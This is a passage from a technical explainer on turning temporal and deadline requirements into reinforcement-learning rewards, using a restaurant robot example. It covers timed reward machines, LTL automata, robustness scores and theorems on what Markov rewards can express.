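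Late arrival needs its own reward. The engineer could add a second requirement with the same trigger and no deadline, worth 60 points. RoboX would then earn 160 points for arriving on time and 60 for arriving late, so a trip of five moves would gain 10 points. Whether late arrival should be rewarded depends on the task. A customer who wants to order can wait a little longer, but a pill that a patient must take before an operation is useless if it arrives afterwards.

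Discounting has the opposite effect and makes the robot hurry, as it does when only the first occurrence earns a reward. "Within 4" treats the first step and the fourth as equally good, but with a discount factor of 0.9, 100 points are worth 100 on the first step and only 72.9 on the fourth. Suppose RoboX can take a crowded shortcut that gets it to the table on the first step with probability 0.75 and otherwise leaves it stuck, or a clear route that always takes four steps. The shortcut has a value of 75 and the clear route 72.9, so the encoding is not faithful, because the optimal policy takes the shortcut and misses a quarter of the deadlines when the clear route would meet them all. At γ = 0.98, the fourth step is worth 94.1, and the optimal policy would take the shortcut only if it worked more than 94.1% of the time.

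Since the countdown shows how many steps have passed, the engineer can correct for discounting by dividing the reward by the discount that applies. With γ = 0.9, arrival on the four steps would earn 100, 111, 123 and 137 points, each worth 100 at the time of the request. For a single request, and ignoring movement costs, the value of a policy is then exactly 100 times its probability of meeting the deadline. Finishing early is still beneficial when other tables are waiting, as the owner presumably wants.

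### Agents that cannot see the time left

A countdown helps only if the agent can observe it. Research in optimal control and dynamic programming had long established that the best action can depend on the remaining time, but Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, found that reinforcement-learning research and its popular benchmarks had largely overlooked this. Training usually consists of episodes that end after a fixed number of steps, and most agents had no information about how many steps were left.

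Their simplest example has two states. The agent starts in the first, where it can stay for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1. The second state is a trap that gives a reward of -1 at every step. The best plan is to stay until the last step and then jump. An agent that cannot see the time has to treat every step in the first state alike. If the episode is longer than one step, the best it can do is never jump.

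In another example, an agent has three steps to reach one of two goals on a grid, with rewards of 50 and 20 and a penalty of 1 for each move. When its state included the remaining time, the agent learned to go to the closest goal if it could reach it in time and to stay still otherwise. When its state left out the time, the agent set off for the closest goal even when it was too far away. Its learning method estimates a cell's value partly from the values of neighbouring cells, and it averages over visits with different amounts of time left. Under the formula that Pardo and colleagues derive for these estimates, a cell four moves from the larger goal has a value of about 12, although an agent starting there can never reach the goal in time. By contrast, the robot that stays put five moves from table 1 is acting on a correct estimate.

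Seeing the time also lets an agent take risks only when it has to. Pardo and colleagues describe a car in a queue that can move forward safely with probability 0.5 per step, or overtake, which succeeds with probability 0.8 and causes a crash with probability 0.1. Suppose the exit is one place ahead and two steps remain. Staying in the queue on the first step and overtaking on the last only if necessary succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. Overtaking on both steps gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, the best an agent without a clock can do.

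Adding the remaining time to the agent's input improved performance and stability on 19 simulated control tasks, most clearly without discounting. A one-legged robot that had to travel as far as possible learned to throw itself forward just before the episode ended.

Such a dive is correct only if the task really ends at the time limit. If the limit exists only for convenience in training, Pardo and colleagues recommend leaving the time out of the state and estimating the rewards that would have followed the cutoff. An agent trained this way in 200-step episodes hopped for at least a million steps. The state should therefore include a deadline that is part of the requirement, but usually not the length of a training episode.

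### Timed reward machines

Countdowns become awkward when a task has several stages with different time limits, or when waiting itself has a price. Roy, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *About Time*, extend reward machines with clocks for such tasks. A timed reward machine has the following additional parts:

- clocks, which all start at zero and advance together;
- guards, which are conditions such as *x* ≤ 4 that a clock must meet before the machine can take a transition;
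- resets, which set chosen clocks back to zero on a transition;
- rewards or costs for waiting in a state of the machine, as well as rewards for its transitions.

The agent also gets delay actions. At each decision it chooses how long to wait and which action to take afterwards, and that action takes one unit of time.

The requirement for table 1 needs one clock *x* and two machine states, "idle" and "waiting". A request moves the machine to "waiting" and resets *x*. When RoboX reaches the table, the machine returns to "idle" by one of two transitions. One has the guard *x* ≤ 4 and gives a reward of 100, and the other has the guard *x* > 4 and gives a reward of 60. A late arrival now earns a smaller reward than a punctual one, but a larger reward than no arrival. The clock can stop once it passes the largest number in any guard, because all higher values are equivalent. Here the state needs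 to store only six clock values, 0 to 4 and "more than 4".

Roy and colleagues illustrate the returns with two runs through the same small environment. The agent has to pass through a state *s*₁, then *s*₂, and finish in *s*₃. In both runs it waits two units at the start, at a cost of 2 per unit, and earns 5 for reaching *s*₁ and 10 for reaching *s*₃. It also waits one more unit on the way. In the first run it does so in *s*₁, where waiting costs 1, and in the second in *s*₂, where it costs 4. Both runs end at time 6. With a discount factor of 0.9 and whole-number time, their returns are

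5 − 2(1 + 0.9) − 0.9³ × 1 + 0.9⁵ × 10 ≈ 6.4,

5 − 2(1 + 0.9) + 0.9⁴ × (10 − 4) ≈ 5.1.

The first run ranks higher because it waits where the penalty for waiting is lower. The 10 points for reaching *s*₃ are discounted to 5.9 in the first run and 6.6 in the second, although the agent arrives at the same time in both, because the discount depends on when the agent makes a decision, before any delay it chooses. Waiting immediately before a rewarded action therefore does not reduce that action's reward. The penalty for waiting also applies only to delays the agent chooses, so if RoboX is busy in the kitchen while table 1 waits, the machine adds no waiting penalty for the time RoboX's actions take.

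### Whole-number and real time

If delays can be any real number, the agent can meet guards that no whole-number delay satisfies. In one example in *About Time*, the agent has to wait more than zero and less than one time unit before its first action. A delay of 0.1 gives a return of about 11.1. With whole-number delays, the comparable choices are 0, which gives −3.7, and 1, which gives −4.1.

Real time also means that there may be no optimal policy. In the same example, the return rises toward 11.3 as the delay approaches zero, but a delay of zero violates the guard, so the agent could always earn slightly more by choosing a shorter delay. Roy and colleagues therefore look for policies that come within a small margin of the best possible return.

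One way to find the best delays is to divide each unit of time into equal parts. This is simple, but with two clocks, halving the size of the parts roughly quadruples the number of possible clock readings. Roy and colleagues prefer a method that uses the fact that guards compare clocks only with whole numbers. The best delays tend to lie very close to the points where a guard starts or stops being true, so the agent only has to choose which whole number to approach and from which side. Roy and colleagues prove that this gives nearly optimal policies when the discount factor is close enough to one.

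### Experiments with timed machines

Roy and colleagues tested their methods in two standard grid worlds. In Taxi, the agent picks up a passenger and takes them to a destination. In Frozen Lake, it visits three places in order while avoiding ten holes, and its moves succeed with probability 0.8. The timed machines added minimum delays and deadlines to these tasks. The next table shows how many combined states of environment, machine and clocks were possible, and how many the agent visited during learning.

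| Task | Whole-number time: possible | Visited | Real time: possible | Visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, first machine | 51,000 | 1,050 | 1,402,500 | 3,148 |
| Taxi, second machine | 127,500 | 910 | 23,358,000 | 2,990 |
| Frozen Lake, first machine | 13,056 | 1,693 | 2,242,368 | 5,763 |
| Frozen Lake, second machine | 768 | 174 | 2,880 | 247 |

Learning took 35 to 184 seconds with whole-number time and 45 to 356 seconds with real time. As in the restaurant, most of these tasks take much less work than the nominal number of states suggests. Roy and colleagues attribute the difference to the many combinations that no policy can reach. The agent may also have missed some states it could have reached, so the table does not show how much of the space an exact planner would have to cover.

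A technique called counterfactual imagining improved learning, with higher returns and shorter episodes in both worlds. After each real step, the program works out the reward the machine would have given if its clocks had shown other times or the agent had waited longer, and the agent learns from these imagined steps as well. This requires no further trials because the designer wrote the machine and knows its rules.

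Real-time policies often earned more than whole-number ones when the task required long delays. Both did better than agents using an ordinary reward machine, but those agents could not choose to wait. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from the clocks and how much from the delay actions.

The last experiment compared two rewards for the same timed task. A taxi had to pick up its passenger after at least 12 units of time, reach a green location within the next 15, and get to the destination within 15 more. The agent did not reliably learn to meet all three limits when its only reward was a single point at the end, but it did when it was also rewarded for meeting each limit along the way. Roy and colleagues describe the two machines as equivalent. Both encode the same time limits, but the second also rewards partial success, so a policy that often gets halfway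 could rank above one that finishes more often.

Timed reward machines would need one more change before RoboX could use them. In the model of Roy and colleagues, the environment does not change during a delay, and the probabilities of what follows do not depend on how long the agent waits. If RoboX chose to wait for three minutes, no customer could call it until the three minutes were over. RoboX could respond to a call while waiting if each delay were limited to a single step and events could happen after it, as with the "do nothing" action in *Optimal by Design*.

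## Turning temporal-logic formulas into reward machines

The encodings for conditions and deadlines each needed their own variable and update rules. A more general method starts from a temporal-logic formula and lets a program work out both. It has four steps:

1. write the requirement as a formula;
2. translate the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a run one step at a time;
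3. combine the automaton with the environment, so that the agent's state includes the automaton's state;
4. attach rewards to the automaton's states or transitions.

Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues set out this method in *LTL and Beyond* (2019) for several formal languages, including regular expressions and the past-time logic of Bacchus and colleagues. An engineer can write each requirement in whichever language suits it and use the same learning algorithms.

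### Formulas on infinite and finite runs

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from propositions, which are true or false at each step, using "and", "or", "not" and the temporal operators "next" and "until". The other operators are abbreviations. "Eventually S" means "true until S", and "always S" means "not eventually not S".

Standard LTL describes infinite runs, but a finite prefix of a run can settle some formulas. A co-safe formula such as "eventually S" is true for good once S happens, while a safe formula such as "always S" is false for good once S fails. No finite prefix can settle "always eventually table 1 pays", because table 1 may or may not pay again. Automata for such formulas check whether a run visits certain states infinitely often.

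A variant called LTLf has the same operators but describes runs that end, as training episodes do. Some formulas therefore change meaning. "Always eventually S" and "eventually always S" both require only that S be true at the last step, because nothing comes after it. "Next S" is false at the last step, whatever S is. Every LTLf formula can be translated into an ordinary finite automaton, and a run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton finishes in a state marked as accepting.

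### Reward machines

Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018. A reward machine consists of

- a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state;
- a rule that gives the next machine state, based on the current one and the propositions that are true on this step;
- a rule that gives the reward for each of these transitions.

A separate labelling function lists the propositions that are true at each step in the environment. The machine's transitions depend on this list, so a detection error can put it in the wrong state.

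The requirement variable for a conditional achieve requirement is already a small reward machine with two states, "inactive" and "in force". Timed reward machines add clocks to this design.

Camacho and colleagues start from a list of formulas, each with its own reward. They translate each formula into an automaton and run all the automata side by side as one machine. On each step, the machine gives the reward for every formula that the run so far satisfies. Its number of states is at most the product of the automata's sizes, so automata with 4, 5 and 6 states give at most 120. The translation is a more serious problem because, in the worst case, the size of an automaton is doubly exponential in the length of its formula.

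Researchers disagree about how often this matters. According to Camacho and colleagues, existing translation tools work well in practice. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, object that translation typically produces large automata in which the original task is hard to recognise. They write the reward machine by hand and use temporal formulas only to detect the events that trigger its transitions.

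### An order that must not spill

Suppose RoboX must "eventually collect the order and then deliver it, and never spill". With F for "eventually" and G for "always", the formula is

F(collect and F deliver) and G(not spill).

Its automaton has four states:

- *waiting*: RoboX has not collected the order, and nothing has spilled;
- *carrying*: RoboX has collected the order but not delivered it, and nothing has spilled;
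- *done*: RoboX has delivered the order, and nothing has spilled;
- *failed*: something has spilled.

Collecting the order moves the automaton from *waiting* to *carrying*, and delivering it moves the automaton from *carrying* to *done*. A spill in any state moves the automaton to *failed*, where it stays. The only accepting state is *done*. In the two runs below, RoboX behaves identically until it has delivered the order.

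| Step | First run | State | Second run | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | enters the kitchen | waiting | enters the kitchen | waiting |
| 2 | collects the order | carrying | collects the order | carrying |
| 3 | enters the dining room | carrying | enters the dining room | carrying |
| 4 | delivers the order | done | delivers the order | done |
| 5 | leaves the table | done | knocks over a glass | failed |
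| 6 | waits | done | waits | failed |

The first run satisfies the formula and the second does not. Whether the rewards reflect this difference depends on when the machine issues them. The totals below ignore discounting.

| Reward rule | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on entering done | 1 | 1 |
| 1 on every step that ends in done | 3 | 1 |
| 1 on entering done, −1 on leaving it | 1 | 0 |
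| 1 at the end of the run if the state is done | 1 | 0 |

If RoboX receives its reward on entry to done, it still gets it when it spills something afterwards. Once the order is on the table, spilling no longer affects its reward, so if moving carefully lowers its return, its optimal policy is to rush away.

Camacho and colleagues use the second rule. It ranks these two runs correctly, but it also favours early delivery. A run that delivers the order on step 2 and spills on step 6 earns 4 points, more than the first run, which has no spill.

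The third rule gives the right total for every finite run, because the penalty cancels the earlier reward. Discounting shrinks the later penalty, so at γ = 0.98 the penalty for a spill 50 steps after delivery cancels only 36% of the reward. The last rule still ranks runs of equal length correctly with discounting, but the agent has to learn from a single reward at the end of each run.

*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses monitors from runtime verification, which checks systems while they run. A monitor gives one of four verdicts: true, currently true, currently false or false. The waiting and carrying states are "currently false", the failed state is "false", and the done state is only "currently true", because a spill remains possible as long as the run continues. A final reward on entry is safe only for a state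 whose verdict is "true". The paper's reward machines nevertheless treat "currently true" as a final success, which is correct only if the task stops there.

Camacho and colleagues give a similar example in which a robot brings coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. They want to reward the delivery only once, so their formula also requires that after the robot gets the coffee, it is in the office only at the last step, if at all. Their machine gives a reward of 1 on delivery and then stops checking, so a robot that steps on a decoration on its way out keeps the reward.

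The engineer therefore has to ask the restaurant owner how long the ban on spills applies. If spills matter only until delivery, the formula should say "no spill until RoboX has delivered the order". Delivery then settles the formula, so the "done" state is permanent and a reward for entering it is correct. If spills matter all evening, the machine has to keep checking for them after delivery.

### The product with the environment

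The third step of the method combines the machine with the environment's MDP. A state of the combined model, called the product, is a pair (*s*, *q*) of an environment state and a machine state. When the agent acts, the environment moves from *s* to *s′* with its usual probability. The labelling function lists the propositions that are true on this move, and the machine's rule then determines *q′* and the reward. Since the machine involves no chance, the probability of moving from (*s*, *q*) to (*s′*, *q′*) is

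- Pr*ₐ*(*s*, *s′*), if *q′* is the state the rule gives;
- 0, otherwise.

The reward now depends only on the current transition of the product, so standard planning and learning algorithms apply. For the restaurant, the four machine states raise the nominal number of states from 734,832 to 2,939,328.

In an experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, an agent had to visit letters on a grid in the right order, and visiting one out of order meant failure. Moving to the letter C could therefore be right or wrong, depending on which letters the agent had already visited. Agents that could see the machine's state learned the task within 1,000 episodes, with or without rewards for intermediate progress. An agent that received only the verdicts, without seeing the state, did not learn it reliably.

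As with timed reward machines, an agent can learn faster from imagined steps, in this case by imagining that the machine is in a different state. Camacho and colleagues' algorithm keeps separate value estimates for each machine state and updates all of them after every step. It learned much faster than standard Q-learning in two grid worlds and a simulation with moving balls.

They also tried adding a bonus to each transition, based on the values of the machine states. This sped up learning further in the grid worlds but not in the simulation. The bonuses do not change which policy is best, even though some of them reward mistakes, because they raise the return of every run by the same amount. In the coffee example with γ = 0.9, the robot gets a bonus of 0.9 for stepping on a decoration before it has the coffee. But a robot that avoids the decorations and never fetches the coffee gets 0.09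 per step, which also adds up to 0.9 after discounting.

Even when the rewards rank policies correctly, an agent may not find the best one. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart while moving first to a region A on the left and then to a region B on the right. Their reward machine gave a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 after the cart had reached A, and 10 while it was in B. In some training runs, the agent settled on the left and scored about 800 points per episode, although a successful policy scored about 3,000. The researchers then added a second machine that ended the episode if the cart spent 300 steps in a row on the left, counting from some point between steps 100 and 200. With this change, all ten training runs reached about 3,000 points.

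### Robustness scores

A formula is either true or false, so a robot that misses the table by a centimetre earns no more than one that never leaves the kitchen. A robustness score replaces the two values with a number that says by how much a run satisfies or violates the formula. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, were early users of such scores as rewards for robots with continuous movements. Their language, truncated linear temporal logic, describes finite runs, and its basic statements compare a measurement with a limit. The score follows from these rules:

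- "*x* is below *c*" scores *c* − *x*;
- "not" reverses the sign;
- "and" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" the higher;
- "always" takes the lowest score over time, and "eventually" the highest.

A positive score means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score means that it does not.

Suppose RoboX must always keep its tray tilted by less than 10 degrees and eventually come within 0.5 metres of table 1. Over three steps, the tilt is 2, 6 and 3 degrees and the distance is 3, 1 and 0.2 metres. The "always" part scores the lowest of 8, 4 and 7, which is 4. The "eventually" part scores the highest of −2.5, −0.5 and 0.3, which is 0.3. The whole formula scores the lower of these, 0.3, so the agent can only improve it by getting closer to the table. If the engineer measures distance in centimetres, the second part scores 30 and the whole formula scores 4, so the agent can only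 improve it by reducing the tray's largest tilt. Li and colleagues warn that an agent may focus entirely on one part of a task if the parts have different scales, and they adjusted the scales by hand.

The researchers tested the robustness score on a robot arm that had to put a slice of bread into a toaster. The arm had to keep its gripper closed until it reached the slot and open afterwards, without hitting the toaster or the table. The policy trained on the robustness score succeeded in all ten trials. A policy trained on a hand-written reward, with weights the researchers had tuned, never learned when to open the gripper. The robustness score also gave the best results in two simulated tasks, although a well-tuned hand-written reward came close on the simpler one. The simulated comparisons somewhat favoured the new method, because the researchers measured performance by the robustness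 score itself.

This score depends on the whole run, so the agent receives it only at the end. For an unfinished run, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues instead compute the lowest and highest scores still possible. For example, once RoboX has tilted its tray by 6 degrees, the "always" part can score at most 4.

### Quantitative reward monitors

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a newer method that gives a graded reward at every step. Each proposition has a value between 0 and 1. In the paper's cart-and-pole task, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls steadily to 0 as the angle reaches 0.209 radians. "Not" turns a value *v* into 1 − *v*, and the other operators take minimums and maximums as before.

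The program builds a monitor from the innermost parts of the formula outwards. For each part, it adds a register, a stored number that the monitor updates at every step. The register for "always balanced" keeps the lowest value of "balanced" so far, and a register for "eventually at the goal" keeps the highest value of "at the goal". The reward is the register for the whole formula multiplied by a weight. The monitor's size grows in proportion to the formula's length. If the run violates a safety formula, the monitor stops the rewards for all other formulas and gives a fixed reward, zero or negative, for the rest of the run. RoboX would still keep any reward it had received before the spill.

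Read literally, the published update rules get the order of events wrong in a formula such as F(collect and F deliver). They combine the current value of "collect" with the highest value of "deliver" so far. If RoboX collects the order on step 2 and delivers it on step 4, "collect" is back at 0 by the time "deliver" is 1, and the monitor pays nothing. If the two events happened in the reverse order, it would pay in full. Two registers with the following updates, both starting at 0, give the right value:

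*m*₁ ← max(*m*₁, collect),

*m*₂ ← max(*m*₂, min(*m*₁, deliver)).

Adalat and Belardinelli's definition of the product is also incomplete, because its states pair an environment state with a monitor state but omit the registers. The reward for "always balanced" depends on the worst angle so far, which neither the environment state nor the monitor state has to record. The agent therefore needs to see the registers too, and because they hold real numbers, the product can have infinitely many states even when the monitor is small.

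The experiments compared three rewards in 12 standard environments: the environment's own hand-written reward, a Boolean monitor that treats propositions as true or false, and the quantitative monitor. The researchers measured task completion with a separate score that the agent never saw, averaged over all training episodes. The table gives half of the results, as percentages.

| Environment | Hand-written | Boolean | Quantitative |
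|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a jointed arm) | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| Pendulum | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Mountain Car | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| Taxi | 71.2 | 46.5 | 52.8 |
| Island Navigation | 96.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |

The quantitative monitor did better than the Boolean one in every environment except Frozen Lake, and it clearly beat the hand-written reward in Mountain Car and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The difference in Acrobot was huge, but the comparison was unequal because the quantitative version gave five times as much weight to reaching the goal and included a second formula that rewarded upward speed. In the grid worlds the gains were mostly small. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that distance is a poor measure of progress there because it ignores obstacles and can lead the agent into dead ends.

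### Signal temporal logic and its memory list

Signal temporal logic (STL) combines numerical measurements with time limits, as in "the tray is level again within two seconds". In the version Li and colleagues considered, every temporal operator needs a time limit. They found this awkward for robots, because someone who wants a beer put in the fridge rarely knows how long opening the door should take. Later versions allow operators without time limits.

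*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) translates STL formulas into one-clock alternating automata. A transition in an alternating automaton can branch in two ways. At an "or", the agent uses an extra action to choose one branch, which must succeed. At an "and", the automaton splits into copies, each with its own clock, and all of them must succeed. Each notification from the kitchen starts a new copy, so the automaton can track the two exact deadlines that a single countdown could not.

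The reward machine stores these copies in a memory list, which is part of the agent's state. Each entry contains a clock reading and the copy's weight in each automaton state. All the weights in the list add up to 1, and when a copy splits, its parts share its weight equally. The reward on each step is a constant, 0.1 in the example below, times the total weight in accepting states.

In this example, an agent must reach the region between positions 3 and 5 and, whenever it leaves, return within one time unit. The machine treats positions near the boundary as partly outside, so at 3.1 it counts the agent as 60% inside. Half of the remaining 40% continues to monitor for later departures, and the other half becomes a new entry that stays pending until the agent returns.

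| Step | Position | Watching | Waiting for return | Returned in time | Too late | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

On step 1, the agent chooses to start watching. By step 4, it is well inside the region, but the clock of the entry created on step 2 reads 1.2, so the weight still pending in that entry is permanently lost. The agent never left the region after step 1, yet it can no longer earn the full reward. This encourages it to stay away from the boundary. As a result, a policy that always satisfies the formula may earn less than the maximum return of 1, although Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy that earns 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1.

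The list can grow without limit, because elapsed times are real numbers and each new obligation may need its own clock. The researchers therefore fix its capacity. When the list is full, the machine discards new entries and treats their weight as failed, so an agent can lose reward for an obligation it later meets.

For their experiments, they used a task much like the order that must not spill, with a deadline added. A position *x* has to satisfy three requirements:

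- sequencing: *x* rises above 3 and later falls below −3;
- stability: after every visit to either of these regions, *x* returns to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps;
- safety: *x* always stays between −6 and 6.

Episodes lasted up to 500 steps, and the list could hold 50 entries. At most one obligation can arise per step, and each is settled within about 30 steps, so 50 entries are enough if the program deletes settled obligations. The five environments ranged from a cart with a pole to a robotic hand, and *x* was the horizontal position of the cart, fingertip, gripper or hand.

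The comparison agents received robustness scores as rewards and had to extract what they needed from past observations. Some saw the last 5, 50 or 500 observations, and another used a recurrent neural network, which learns what to remember. Without the stability requirement, the reward-machine agents quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 100%. They did better than the comparison agents in every environment except Fetch, a robot-arm task, where the others were competitive. With all three requirements, the reward-machine agents reached optimal or near-optimal satisfaction rates, while the performance of the others fell sharply. The two groups differed in both memory and rewards, so the experiment does not show which of these caused the gap.

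Bozkurt and colleagues also tested a version of their machine that treats every position as either inside or outside. It satisfied the formulas about as often but usually had lower robustness scores, so the graded weights seem to add a safety margin rather than make success more likely.

### Counting and describing objects

Some requirements cannot be expressed by any finite reward machine. If RoboX has to deliver exactly as many dishes as customers have ordered, with no upper limit on orders, a machine with finitely many states will eventually run out of states to track the count. Monitors written in the Runtime Monitoring Language, which Donnelly and colleagues used, can store numbers and compare them later. In one test, the agent read a number between 1 and 10 and then had to visit a letter that many times, and it learned the task for every number. However, a monitor may have infinitely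 many states, in which case standard table-based learning is not guaranteed to converge. Communication with the monitor also slowed their prototype down. The agent learned more slowly than a rival method that used counters and imagined experiences, although that method's machine had been built only for numbers up to 3.

*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) replaces simple propositions with first-order formulas, which can describe objects and their properties and use "for all" and "there exists". An engineer can write that a robot is within a certain distance of a box, that the box has the ID H123 and that it weighs less than 10, without programming a detector for each condition. A general-purpose solver checks at every step which of these statements are true, and the rest of the method is unchanged. No algorithm can decide satisfiability for every formula in the full language,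 so Olivieri and colleagues leave out the operators that compare a variable's current value with its value at the next step. The rewards are also sparse, and in the hardest of their simulated parking tasks, the agent learned a successful policy only when they combined imagined machine states with a second technique, which treats the final state of a failed run as if it had been the goal.

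## When the highest reward is not the best chance of meeting the requirement

Even if the formula is true of exactly the runs the restaurant owner would accept, the reward can still favour the wrong policy. For a policy π, let P(π) be the probability that a run satisfies the formula, and let J(π) be the expected return. Under a faithful encoding, every policy that maximises J also maximises P.

An encoding can be faithful in one environment but not in another, so an engineer who doesn't know the transition probabilities needs an encoding that is faithful in every environment. The table shows whether some common rewards pass this stricter test when environments have finitely many states.

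| Requirement | Reward | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Eventually S | 1 the first time S is true, no discounting | yes |
| Eventually S | the same, with discounting | no |
| Always S | 1 per step until S first fails, long-run average | yes |
| Always S | the same, with discounting | no |
| Any formula, on runs of fixed length | 1 at the end if the formula is true | yes, even with discounting |
| Any formula with a robustness score | the score at the end | no |

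### Late success and averaged scores

Discounting can make an early gamble worth more than certain success later, as it did with the crowded shortcut to table 1. At γ = 0.9, certain success after ten steps is worth 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349, while a gamble that succeeds immediately with probability 0.6 and otherwise never succeeds is worth 0.6.

Any discount factor above about 0.9502 would rank these two correctly. But at γ = 0.99, the gamble has a higher expected return than a certain success that comes after 51 steps. Every finite environment has some factor below one that is high enough, but no single one works for all of them.

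Even without discounting, a policy can have a higher average robustness score than another and still break the requirement more often. Suppose RoboX must keep its tray tilted by less than 10 degrees, and a run's score is 10 minus the largest tilt. One policy keeps the tray level in 20% of runs and tilts it to 11 degrees in the rest, so its average score is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. Another policy tilts the tray to 9 degrees in every run, for an average of 1. The first policy ranks higher, although it breaks the requirement in 80% of runs and the second never does. Bozkurt and colleagues give this kind of reversal as their reason for maximising the probability of satisfaction and using average robustness only for evaluation.

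Capping the scores at 1 would fix this example but not the general problem. A policy that scores 1 in half of its runs and −0.1 in the other half averages 0.45, which beats a policy that always scores 0.2, even though the second always meets the requirement. Giving 1 for every positive score and 0 for every negative one makes the average reward equal the chance of meeting the requirement, but the agent no longer learns how close it came.

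Another problem arises when the agent receives the running score as a reward at every step and the rewards add up. Suppose the tilt is 2 degrees for nine steps and 12 degrees on the tenth. The running score is 8 nine times and then −2, for a total of 70. A second run with a constant tilt of 7 degrees scores 3 ten times, for a total of only 30, even though only the second run meets the requirement. An engineer can avoid this by rewarding only the change in the running score. Without discounting, the changes add up to the final score, which is −2 for the first run and 3 for the second. This does not solve the averaging problem.

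### A penalty that no size can fix

All of these rewards use the right information about the run but combine it badly. Other rewards fail because the state leaves something out. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, describe an agent that has to reach a goal without ever entering a bad state, such as bumping into a table. It has two options:

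- the bumpy route, which passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal;
- the risky route, which reaches the goal cleanly with probability 1 − *p* and otherwise leaves the agent stuck in a bad state forever.

Only the risky route can meet the requirement. Suppose the goal is worth 1, each step in a bad state costs *r*, and γ is 0.8. The bumpy route has an expected discounted penalty of 0.8*r*. On the risky route, the penalty repeats forever if the agent gets stuck, so the expected discounted penalty is 4*pr*. If *p* is 0.1, this is 0.4*r*, and any *r* above 0.16 makes the risky route optimal. If *p* is 0.3, it is 1.2*r*, which is more than the bumpy route's penalty, so raising *r* only increases the risky route's disadvantage and no penalty can make it optimal.

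In general, a penalty can work only if *p*, the chance of getting stuck, is below 1 − γ. A discount factor closer to one helped with late success, but it makes this problem worse because it lowers that limit. At γ = 0.98, no penalty works once *p* reaches 2%.

One bit of memory that records whether the agent has been in a bad state solves the problem. Littman and colleagues describe a penalty for the first bad state only, but its size would still have to depend on *p* (above 0.34 for *p* = 0.3, and above 7.2 for *p* = 0.9). It is simpler to reward the goal only if the agent has not yet been in a bad state. The bumpy route then earns nothing, and the risky route is better for every *p* below 1.

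### What a Markovian reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied such limits in general. Their theorem rests on these premises:

- the environment has finitely many states and actions, and the designer cannot add memory to the states;
- the reward is Markovian;
- policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state;
- a reward expresses a task if the expected returns from the starting state agree with it.

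"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers three kinds of task. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, in which case the reward must make all of them optimal and every other policy worse. It can also be an ordering of policies, or an ordering of runs of a fixed length. For each kind, the paper proves that no Markov reward function can express some of the tasks.

Their counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. In a restaurant version, RoboX alternates forever between tables 1 and 2 and serves soup or salad on each visit. The owner wants one table to get soup and the other salad, and doesn't mind which. Let *a*(*x*) be the reward for serving dish *x* at table 1, and *b*(*y*) the reward for serving dish *y* at table 2. A policy that serves *x* and *y* has the return

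(*a*(*x*) + γ*b*(*y*)) / (1 − γ²).

"Soup, then salad" must beat "soup, then soup", which requires *b*(salad) > *b*(soup). But "salad, then soup" must also beat "salad, then salad", which requires *b*(soup) > *b*(salad). No reward satisfies both conditions. Changing the discount factor γ does not help, because γ appears in neither condition.

Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the tasks had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The researchers also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task or reports that none exists. However, its input includes the transition probabilities and a list of the acceptable policies, so the designer must already know which behaviour is right.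 Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

The restaurant example becomes easy if the agent remembers the last dish it served. RoboX earns a reward at table 2 if the dish differs from the one it just served at table 1. The same approach works for another of the paper's examples, in which an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction but may choose which. There, the state only needs to record the direction of the first move.

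### Limits that memory does not remove

Faithfulness is a weaker condition than the one Abel and colleagues use, because it does not require all acceptable policies to be optimal. If the state contains enough memory, an engineer who already knows one best policy can satisfy it by giving a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the action that policy prescribes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that a Markovian reward can single out any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, but they consider this standard too weak. An agent rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of the other policies matters too. A policy that differs from the best one in a single state could have the second-highest return and never meet the requirement.

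They therefore ask when a reward can rank all policies as a task does, and they study three kinds of task.

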